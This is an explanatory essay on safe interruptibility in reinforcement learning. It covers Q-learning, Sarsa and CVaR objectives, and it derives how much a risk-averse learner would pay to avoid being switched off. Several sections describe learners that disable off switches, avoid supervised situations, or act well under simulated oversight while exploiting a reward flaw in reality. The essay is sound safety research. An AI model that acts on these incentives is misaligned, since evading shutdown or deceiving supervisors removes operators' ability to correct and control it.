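# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the incentive to avoid interruption

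## Interruption, return and risk: the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, uses trial and error to work out how to act, guided by a numerical reward. Most learners are trained to get the highest average reward, while risk-sensitive learners are trained to make their worst results less bad. Suppose a risk-sensitive warehouse robot fetches boxes from a yard, and an operator sometimes switches it off mid-trip because rain has started or someone is in the way. A trip cut short earns little reward, so these trips will probably be among the robot's worst, which are the ones that training is meant to improve. The robot could improve its results by driving so that nobody needs to stop it, but it could also do so by staying indoors or disabling the switch. The question is whether, and how strongly, the training encourages the robot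 to stay indoors or disable the switch.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns 0. If each choice counts as one job, these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. An interruption can therefore change what a learner does even when the learner maximizes only average reward.

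### States, rewards and learning rules

At each step the learner observes a *state* (where the robot is, what it is carrying), picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing it. In many tasks the interaction stops when it reaches a terminal state and then starts afresh, and one such run is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

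$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A two-step pause therefore lowers the value of the reward even if the robot still finishes the job.

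The rewards, the changes of state and the policy itself can each be random, so the return is random too. A *risk-neutral* learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return and ignores how much the return varies around that average.

Learning rules differ in their *update target*, the quantity towards which a rule moves its current estimate. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose a step has led from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$. Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards

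$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, whether or not the learner goes on to take that action. Sarsa uses $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that really comes next. Both rules build the target partly out of their own existing estimates, a practice that goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn the value of one policy from data that another policy generated, such as old logs. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of what the learner actually does, including its exploratory mistakes. This is sometimes an advantage. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* points out that ignoring the learner's actual behaviour can be dangerous when large negative rewards are possible.

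Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high returns followed them and less probable when low ones did. The plain version, REINFORCE, uses the complete return of the episode, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so it has no bootstrapped target. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used descendant, adds a learned value estimate and so reintroduces bootstrapping.

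### Three models of an interruption

When an operator presses a button, the event can enter the learner's data in quite different forms, and the form determines the update target.

Orseau and Armstrong model it as an *action override*. The environment works as before, but another policy temporarily chooses the learner's actions. If $\pi$ is the learner's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ the interruption policy ("stop all motion", say), the learner in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

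$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a|s),$$

where $I(s)$ says how far the state calls for interruption and $\theta$ caps the probability, so that the learner still gets to explore. These two numbers do not describe how often a human presses the button. They describe how likely the robot is to obey once somebody has, which is why Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent and not of the environment.

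Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruption. Suppose the next state offers "carry on", with an estimate of 10, and "halt", with an estimate of 2, and the operator forces a halt. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the Q-learning target is 10 and the Sarsa target is 2, so only Sarsa lowers its estimate for the step that led to the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems on *safe interruptibility*, the property that interruptions during learning have no lasting effect on the learned policy, depend on this difference.

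*Termination* treats the switch-off as the real end of the episode. The learner counts no reward after it, so the update target is $r$ alone. This creates the most direct incentive to avoid being switched off because, as Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) observes, a reinforcement learner receives less reward when a trial ends early.

*Truncation* is a cut-off in the data that the learner does not treat as the end of the task. The target keeps its bootstrapped part, $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ estimates the return still to come from the state where the data stop. Pardo and colleagues devised this rule for time limits used only for convenience in training, but they consider it valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause. An operator's use of an off switch would seem to qualify. If the reward at switch-off is 0, the estimate for the next state is 40 and $\gamma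 = 0.9$, the target is 0 under termination and 36 under truncation.

Programmers do not always choose between termination and truncation on purpose. Gym, a common interface for training environments, used to report the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". The Farama Foundation, which maintains its successor Gymnasium, split the flag in two because so much code treated every ending as a termination. In July 2022 the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network) and found one that handled the distinction correctly, according to its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Even with two flags, someone has to decide which endings count as terminations. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling down under termination and a robot going out of bounds under truncation. If a switch press reaches the learner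 through the old single flag, it counts as a termination, whatever the operator intended.

Labelling an episode as truncated does not by itself change the plain REINFORCE update, because that update has no bootstrapped term to keep. It uses only the rewards collected before the truncation, unless the programmer adds an estimate of the missing rewards.

### Three ways of avoiding an interruption

A robot that slows down near people gives the operator no reason to reach for the switch. This is avoidance of a harmless and indeed welcome kind: the operator can still stop the robot at any moment and merely doesn't need to. (A robot that only hid its mistakes would be another matter. That works by taking away the operator's information, and it belongs with tampering.)

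Orseau and Armstrong's robot stays indoors sorting boxes, away from the place where intervention happens. Oversight has failed in a practical sense, even though nobody has touched the switch, because supervising the more important job has stopped it from getting done.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment built to test whether a learner will disable its interruption outright. The learner moves about a small grid, losing 1 point at every step, and must pass through a corridor cell to reach a goal worth 50. In that cell there is a 50% chance of an interruption, which holds the learner in place until the episode ends while the losses continue. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so an interrupted one should return −100 and a finished one somewhat less than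 +50. The few points lost by walking to the button are small by comparison. Unlike an action override, the interruption here is part of the environment, and all the lost points count towards the learner's return.

An agent can avoid interruption by staying away from situations where it can be interrupted, disabling the interruption mechanism, or behaving well. Only the first two defeat oversight. A training signal that contains only rewards does not represent this distinction, and will favour whichever of the three raises the objective most easily.

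A learner can have an incentive to seek interruption as well as to avoid it. If shutdown gives a return of 0, a learner that would otherwise get a positive return gains by preventing shutdown, and one that would otherwise get a negative return gains by causing it. Leike and colleagues therefore ask for learners that neither seek nor avoid interruption. For a risk-sensitive learner, too, an interruption is a bad outcome only if the interrupted episode's return is low compared with the returns of other episodes.

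### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let $Z$ be the return of an episode under some policy, and let $\alpha$ be a fraction such as 0.2. The *value-at-risk* $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ is the smallest number $z$ for which the probability that $Z \le z$ is at least $\alpha$. It marks the edge of the bad tail. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For continuous returns Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, define it as the expected return given that the return is no higher than the value-at-risk. A formula that also works when returns come in lumps is

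$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(b - Z)^+]}{\alpha} \,\right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One picks a threshold $b$, works out the average shortfall below it, scales that up by $1/\alpha$ and subtracts it from $b$. The value-at-risk is always one of the best choices of $b$. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, work with the mirror image for costs, $v + \mathbb{E}[(C - v)^+]/(1-\phi)$. Setting $Z = -C$, $b = -v$ and $\alpha = 1 - \phi$ and flipping the overall sign gives the expression to maximise above.

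Suppose ten returns are equally likely: 1, 3, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 13. Their mean is 9. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the tail consists of the two worst, so the value-at-risk is 3 and the CVaR is $(1+3)/2 = 2$. The formula gives the same CVaR at $b = 3$. The only shortfall is 2, in one case out of ten, so the average shortfall is 0.2. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives 1, and $3 - 1 = 2$. Thresholds on either side of the best range give lower values, such as 1.5 at $b = 2$ and 0.5 at $b = 10$.

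At $\alpha = 0.25$ the tail covers two and a half outcomes, and the value-at-risk rises to 8. The formula therefore counts only half of the 8 and gives $(1 + 3 + 4)/2.5 = 3.2$. Averaging everything at or below 8 would instead give 4, because it would include 30% of the outcomes. The difference matters in practice because interrupted returns often share the same value (many trips ending at exactly 0, for example).

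Changing the best return from 13 to 100 would raise the mean to 17.7 but leave the CVaR at level 0.2 unchanged. If the returns of 1 and 3 came from trips the operator had cut short, a learner with this objective would be judged only on interrupted trips.

Engineers have ordinary reasons for wanting such an objective. Godbout and colleagues name healthcare, autonomous driving and financial planning as fields where disastrous outcomes can occur even when the average is good. For example, a learner planning a surgical path to an organ may find that the shorter path passes too close to an artery. Maximising CVaR gives up some expected return to avoid such outcomes. People outside the field can also understand the measure, which helps because they may have a say in designing the system. These reasons have nothing to do with off switches, so a team could adopt CVaR for safety without considering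 the operator's button.

A risk measure can be static or nested. A *static* risk measure applies once, to the return of the whole episode, and is the objective that Godbout and colleagues study. A *nested* risk measure applies at every step, to the reward of that step plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. For example, suppose an episode has two steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 decided by a fair coin toss, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting. The return is 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the static CVaR is the mean of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. The nested calculation starts at the last step, where the worse half of outcomes is a reward of 0, so the CVaR is 0. Adding this to the first step's reward and taking the worse half again gives a nested value of 0. The nested value is lower in this example because the calculation keeps only the worse half of outcomes at each step.

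Under the static measure, whether an event puts an episode in the worst 20% depends on what the learner has already earned, so the best policy may have to take account of the past as well as the present state. Godbout and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, accepting that these may fall short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues instead study the CVaR of the cost of a single operating period once the system has settled down. Their measure does not distinguish a long run of costly periods from the same number scattered over time, so ten separate one-minute stoppages would count the same as one ten-minute stoppage.

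Research on interruptibility and research on risk-sensitive learning have developed largely separately. Orseau and Armstrong take expected return as the learner's goal throughout, while Godbout and colleagues attribute risk to randomness in the rewards, the transitions and the policy, not to an operator. No published experiment appears to train a tail-focused learner with an off switch, so the available evidence consists of theorems about risk-neutral learners, experiments on related problems, and calculation.

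## What the safe-interruptibility theorems prove

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning rules, need not learn to avoid interruptions. This is surprising because interruptions lower the average reward of whatever leads up to them, so one would expect any learner that maximises average reward to avoid them. The result depends on conditions that practical systems often don't meet, and later work changed the usual explanation of why it holds.

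### The definition

The definition builds on the action override. In state $s$ at step $t$, the learner follows the interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ with probability $\theta_t I(s)$ and its own policy $\pi$ otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong call this mixture the *interruptible policy* and call $I$ the *initiation function*. A sensor that detects the edge of a cliff or a signal from the operator's remote control might set $I$ to 1.

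The bound $\theta_t$ on the probability of obeying an interruption has to stay below 1 during training, because a learner that always obeyed in some state would never find out what its other actions do there. It also has to rise towards 1 over time, or some interruptions would keep failing indefinitely. One schedule that satisfies the theorems is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, with random exploration shrinking as $c/\log t$. This schedule rises slowly, and with $c' = 1$ a learner at its millionth step still ignores about one interruption in fourteen. Another schedule is $1 - c'/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. Again with $c' = 1$, the failure rate in a state falls to one in a hundred after 10,000 visits.

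To define safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong compare two ways of carrying on from the same point. Let $h_t$ be the history that the interrupted learner has produced by time $t$, and let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the *value* of policy $\pi$ from there, meaning the expected discounted sum of all later rewards if nobody interrupts again. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest such value. The learner's own policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some schedule $\theta_t \to 1$ under which

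$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \right] = 0$$

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to vanish. Orseau and Armstrong use the weaker version for an idealised learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

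Safe interruptibility requires the learner to end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Interruptions may bias it early on, provided the bias eventually fades, however long that takes. This requirement is awkward for planned shutdowns, because a robot that acts as though no interruption is coming has no reason to put down its load before a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong treat scheduled interruptions as a separate problem that may need a completely different solution.

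### A policy that fails

The definition rules out some policies that are optimal in the ordinary sense. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state environment. In state $s_1$, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and leads back to $s_1$, while action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a$ gives a reward of 1 and $b$ gives 0, and an interruption forces the learner to take $b$. The discount factor is 0.5.

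Without interruptions, the best policy always takes $a$ and has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Now let the learner obey interruptions in $s_2$ with probability $\theta \geq 0.5$. Starting in $s_1$, action $a$ still pays 1 on the first step. On the second step the average reward is at most 0.5. Even if every later step paid the full 1, the total would be no more than

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75.$$

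Staying in $s_1$ and taking $b$ forever has value $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$, so once interruptions count, the best policy is to stay. By the same bound, staying is better for any $\theta$ above 0.4. The learner then never enters $s_2$ and is never interrupted, like the warehouse robot that sorts boxes indoors. Its policy falls short of the uninterrupted optimum by 0.2 at every step, and because this gap never shrinks, the learner fails even the weaker version of the definition.

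This learner reasons correctly, because 1.8 is the most reward it can collect. A safely interruptible learner would keep entering $s_2$ and losing reward there. Safe interruptibility therefore requires a learner that, in one respect, does not maximise the reward it actually receives.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning has this property because its update target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, contains neither $\theta$ nor $\pi^{INT}$. Interruptions affect which actions the learner takes, and so which entries in its table of estimates it updates and how often. But after an action, the reward and next state have the same probabilities whether the learner chose the action or the operator forced it. If every state-action pair keeps occurring, the estimates converge to the same values as they would without interruptions.

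In the two-state example, when the learner is interrupted in $s_2$, Q-learning updates only its estimate for $b$ there, which is correctly low. The estimate for $a$ in $s_2$ stays at 2. Since the target uses the higher of the two estimates, the estimate for $a$ in $s_1$, which leads to $s_2$, also stays at $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Taking $b$ once in $s_1$ and acting optimally afterwards is worth $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$, so the learner still prefers $a$ in $s_1$, however often the operator has stopped it in $s_2$.

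Sarsa puts the action that really comes next into its target. Its estimates settle on values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \theta I(s')\, Q(s', a^{INT}) + (1 - \theta I(s')) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right],$$

where $a^{INT}$ is the action that the interruption policy selects in the next state $s'$, and the expectation covers both $s'$ and any randomness in that selection. As $\theta$ rises towards 1, the forced action takes over the estimate wherever $I(s') = 1$. In the example, the estimate for going to $s_2$ drops to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to stay in $s_1$.

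Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the learner's own policy, even if the operator has just forced a different one. The robot still halts as ordered, but the target no longer depends on $\theta$, and Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same assumptions as Q-learning. They could not say whether every algorithm can be fixed in a similar way, and they named policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as an unclear case.

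### Intended and executed actions

Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not. In 2017, Leike and colleagues attributed this difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Safe Sarsa is hard to fit into that explanation, because it ignores interruptions even though it learns the value of its own current policy, as an on-policy method should.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict the outcome. They add to the usual model of an environment a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It covers an operator's override, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, a worn-out motor, and errors from compressing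 a policy to fit on cheap hardware. Because the function can depend on the whole policy as well as the current action, it can also describe a supervisor who runs the learner in simulation before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt then compare objectives that all pick out the same best policy as long as intended and executed actions agree.

The most direct approach is *reward maximisation*, which chooses the policy with the highest expected return when all modifications are in force. Evolution strategies work this way, trying variants of a policy and moving towards the ones that score well. These methods take full account of interruptions because interruptions affect the score.

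*Bellman optimality*, the objective behind Q-learning, defines the value of each action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy picks the action with the highest value. $P_A$ does not appear in these equations, so their solution is the best policy for an environment without modifications. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from temporary overrides to modifications of any kind, including ones that depend on the policy.

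Sarsa uses the *policy value* objective: it estimates the value of the current policy, then uses those estimates to improve the policy. When actions can be modified, its target could include either the next action the agent intended or the one actually executed. Langlois and Everitt call these versions *virtual* and *empirical* Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe Sarsa, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning even though it is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind, accounts for modifications at all future steps but not at the present one, because its estimate for an action assumes that the action is carried out.

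So for learners that build their targets from $Q$, interruptions affect the estimates if the target uses the executed next action, but not if it uses the intended or the best available next action.

The empirical version's equations may also have no solution, meaning that no policy is consistent with its own estimates. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 is worth more than 2 unless the policy picks it with certainty, in which case the environment swaps it for action 2. If the policy is certain to pick action 3, the estimate for that action falls to −0.8, so action 1 looks better. If the policy is any less certain, the estimate rises above 2, so action 3 looks better.

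Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two kinds of incentive to get round a modification. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the learner gains by steering towards states where the modification restricts it less, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it gains by choosing a policy that does not trigger the modification, such as one that looks harmless to an inspecting supervisor. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, while Bellman optimality and the virtual version create neither. The empirical version creates only the state incentive, so ordinary Sarsa may learn to disable an off switch but has no incentive to appear harmless to a supervisor.

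### Off switches, whisky and simulated supervision

In 2017 Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network learners on their off-switch grid, where a corridor cell interrupts the learner half the time and a button disables the interruption. The learners were A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly using value estimates, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The researchers trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, though their plotted scores differed by only 4 points.

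This result depends on which action the program records during an interruption. When the corridor cell interrupts the learner, the program replaces its action, typically "left", with "up". Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow so that it updated its estimate for "up", the action carried out. If the program records "left", being stuck for the rest of the episode looks like a consequence of going left, so the interruption becomes part of the environment and the theorem does not apply. If it records "up", the interruption is an action override, which Q-learning can ignore.

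Rainbow is also the learner in this literature that comes closest to a risk-sensitive one. Most value-based learners store a single average return for each action. Rainbow stores a distribution of possible returns, in this experiment as probabilities over 100 fixed values, so it has the information a tail-focused learner would need. But it picks the action with the highest mean return, so its indifference to the off switch is a result about risk-neutral learning.

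A second grid shows the harm of ignoring modifications. A flask of whisky on the way to the gold is worth 5 points and the gold is worth 50, but a learner that drinks the whisky moves randomly 90% of the time from then on. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when Sarsa's target replaced Q-learning's. It also learned to avoid the whisky when its target included the rewards from three actual steps instead of one, so Leike and colleagues switched that feature off. Such multi-step targets are common in practice, and they make the target depend on executed actions even in a learner that most people would call off-policy.

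Four years later, Langlois and Everitt rebuilt both grids for learners that store values in a table instead of using a neural network. They made the whisky grid smaller so that learning would be easier. Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa behaved as they had in 2017. Every run of a given learner ended with the same policy, although the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in the figures and 10 in the appendix.

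Langlois and Everitt also designed an environment, *Simulation-Oversight*, to separate the objectives more sharply. The learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given learner ended in the same policy.

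| Learner | Next action in the target | Choice in Simulation-Oversight | Average return | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best available | reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | intended | reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed | simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | none | reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | yes | no |

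The average returns here are calculated from the published rewards and the 10% chance of a switch. For comparison, a learner that chose reality and completed the task honestly in both places would average 1.8.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor repeatedly intervened. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody checked its behaviour. The evolution strategy scored highest by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring learners may be preferable because they make the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That seems right if the supervisor reads the logs and then fixes the reward. It is less reassuring if nobody does, because a learner that never adapts to correction will need correcting indefinitely.

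In the last two columns of the table, every learner either left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, or disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer can sometimes get good behaviour in both cases by choosing what the program records. If it stores the drunken learner's intended moves, the random stumbling counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification to the learner's behaviour depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state.

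Policy gradients do not fit neatly into any of these rows. In a further test, Langlois and Everitt gave the learners three options worth 1, 0 and −1 and a mechanism that favoured whichever options the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to request the worst option and averaged 0.55. Q-learning requested the best one and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its requests almost evenly between the options worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the mechanism nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. Together with the case that Orseau and Armstrong left open, this means that neither set of theorems covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

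### A test with limited training

The theorems describe what happens in the limit, which a real learner never reaches. Richard Möhn studied shorter training in two informal notebooks, with runs from early 2017. He used Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each update back to recently visited states. The task was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and he interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. In the first notebook, *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, he reported that interruption made Sarsa(λ) spend 4 to 6 times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning 2 to 3 times as many.

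Möhn later withdrew these conclusions. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line and come back, and the steps after its return still counted. An interrupted cart had no such steps, so the comparison was biased even for a learner that ignored interruptions. For the revised notebook, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, he discarded everything after the first crossing and collected ten times as much data. The average position of the cart moved from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa(λ) and from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning. These shifts are less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the cart's position, and Möhn drew no firm conclusion from them.

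If the shift is real, it was larger for Q-learning than for Sarsa. The theorems do not apply to this result, though they might lead one to expect the opposite. Möhn's interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0 instead of overriding the agent's action, and termination lowers the estimates of both Q-learning and Sarsa. His learners also trained for only 200 episodes at a time with a fixed amount of exploration, and they estimated values with a formula shared across states instead of a separate entry for each state.

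### Several learners at once

Interrupting one agent can also affect what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car can learn to prevent the interruptions by tailgating.

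With several learners, there may be no single best policy to converge to, since each learner's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with an optimal policy. Their *dynamic safe interruptibility* requires that learners still try every action infinitely often in every state, and that, given the current estimates, the state and the action, each update has the same probability distribution for every value of $\theta$. Q-learning meets these requirements for a single learner. It also meets them for a group if every learner can see everyone's actions and keeps estimates for each combination of actions.

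Safe interruptibility fails when each learner sees only its own actions. Suppose two learners each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 point if their choices match. The second learner currently prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time by choosing at random, but an operator forces it to choose 1 with probability $\theta$. When the first learner chooses 0, the probability of a match is $0.1(1-\theta)$, which is 10% without interruptions and 1% at $\theta = 0.9$. The second learner is part of the first learner's environment, so overriding it changes that environment. Even with ordinary Q-learning, the first learner's estimate for choosing 0 depends on how often the operator overrides the second learner.

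El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every learner when any of them has been interrupted and discarding the data from that step. The fix relies on the override model, in which an interruption does not depend on the state that the current step is about to lead to. Discarding whole episodes that contain an interruption, however, can introduce a bias, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example.

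### What the proofs rely on

The most restrictive assumption is that interruption only overrides the learner's action. Given the current state and the action carried out, the reward and the next state must have the same probabilities whether or not the operator intervenes. An off switch that ends the episode breaks this assumption if the learner treats the ending as a terminal state. An operator who adds a penalty when pressing the button also breaks it.

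The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the learner can reach any state from any other. A permanent shutdown violates this assumption because the learner cannot leave that state. In the gridworlds, the environment resets after each episode, which avoids the problem in training, but a deployed robot that can permanently disable its own off switch has no such reset.

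Infinite exploration also requires the operator to accept that the button will sometimes fail during training, in every state where interruption is possible, including the dangerous ones. If the button always works, the learner may never find out how good its own actions are in those states, and the proof no longer guarantees that interruptions won't affect the policy it learns.

The theorems also assume learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and a separate table entry for each state and action. Langlois and Everitt used a fixed learning rate on the off-switch grid because shrinking rates made learning there extremely slow. Late in training, some runs of Virtual Sarsa began to alternate between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to instability caused by the fixed rate. Neural networks have no separate entries, so an update in one state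 changes the estimates in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions lead to. The Rainbow result suggests that the theory can still hold in a small grid when these assumptions are not met, but it covers only one algorithm in one environment.

The argument uses expectation both to define the optimal policy and to prove convergence. The value $V^{\pi}$ is an expected sum of rewards, and the optimal policy maximizes it. During learning, each target is noisy, but with shrinking learning rates the estimate settles on the average of the targets it has seen. An error in the table makes the average target wrong by at most $\gamma$ times as much, so the errors shrink to zero.

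The learning target also relies on the expectation, though less visibly. The expected return of an episode is the expected reward now plus the discounted expected return from the next state. A risk-neutral learner can therefore ignore the reward it has already received and choose the best action in each state separately, so a table of states and actions is enough. If a risk measure such as CVaR replaces the expectation, the return may not split this way.

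Q-learning's target does not contain $\theta$ because of the override assumption and because the target uses the best available next action instead of the executed one. Neither reason depends on expectation. El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition makes this explicit by requiring the whole distribution of the update, not just its average, to stay the same.

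## How much weight a tail-focused objective gives to an interruption

Even Q-learning counts the reward lost to an interruption if the interruption does more than override an action. How much a learner would give up to prevent that loss depends on its objective. The comparison between a risk-neutral objective and CVaR follows from their definitions alone. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for off switches, though the same formula is found in insurance mathematics.

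Suppose an episode returns $W$ without an interruption and $W - L$ if the operator interrupts, which happens with probability $p$. Suppose also that the learner can rule out interruption, perhaps by taking a detour to a button that disables the interruption switch, and that doing so guarantees a return of $W - c$, where $c$ is fixed. The largest $c$ the learner would accept measures the strength of its incentive to avoid interruption.

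A risk-neutral learner that leaves the switch alone expects $W - pL$, so it gains by paying anything up to $pL$.

For a learner that maximises CVaR at level $\alpha$, only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes counts. If $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$, interrupted episodes fill part of this tail and ordinary episodes fill the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{p(W - L) + (\alpha - p)W}{\alpha} = W - \frac{p}{\alpha}L.$$

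If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, interrupted episodes fill the whole tail and the CVaR is $W - L$. The learner therefore gains by paying anything up to

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right) L.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $p = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, interrupted episodes make up a fifth of the tail, so the CVaR learner would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to avoid interruption, compared with 0.01 for the risk-neutral learner.

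The CVaR learner's limit is $1/\alpha$ times the risk-neutral one when $p$ is below $\alpha$, and $1/p$ times when $p is above it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the factor is 20 for an interruption that happens in 1% of episodes and 2 for one that happens in half of them. Switching to CVaR therefore raises the limit by the largest factor when operators seldom intervene, which is presumably how most people would like a deployed system to run.

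Insurers face the same sum when they price a policy. *The distortion principle for insurance pricing* (2018) gives the CVaR premium for a random loss as

$$\int_0^\infty \min\left\{ \frac{1 - F(x)}{1 - \alpha'},\, 1 \right\} dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the loss is at most $x$, and $\alpha'$ is a confidence level, equal to $1 - \alpha$ in the notation used here. For a loss of $L$ with probability $p$, the numerator is $p$ up to $x = L$ and 0 beyond it, so the premium comes to $\min(1, p/\alpha)L$. The CVaR learner treats the off switch as a risk to insure against, and this is the most it would pay for full cover.

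### An adversary with a budget

There is a second way to define CVaR, which shows where the factor $1/\alpha$ comes from. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it as the lowest average that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \mathbb{E}[\xi Z], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

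The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$. No factor may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the adversary can't change anything, so CVaR equals the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the adversary can concentrate the probability on the worst outcome.

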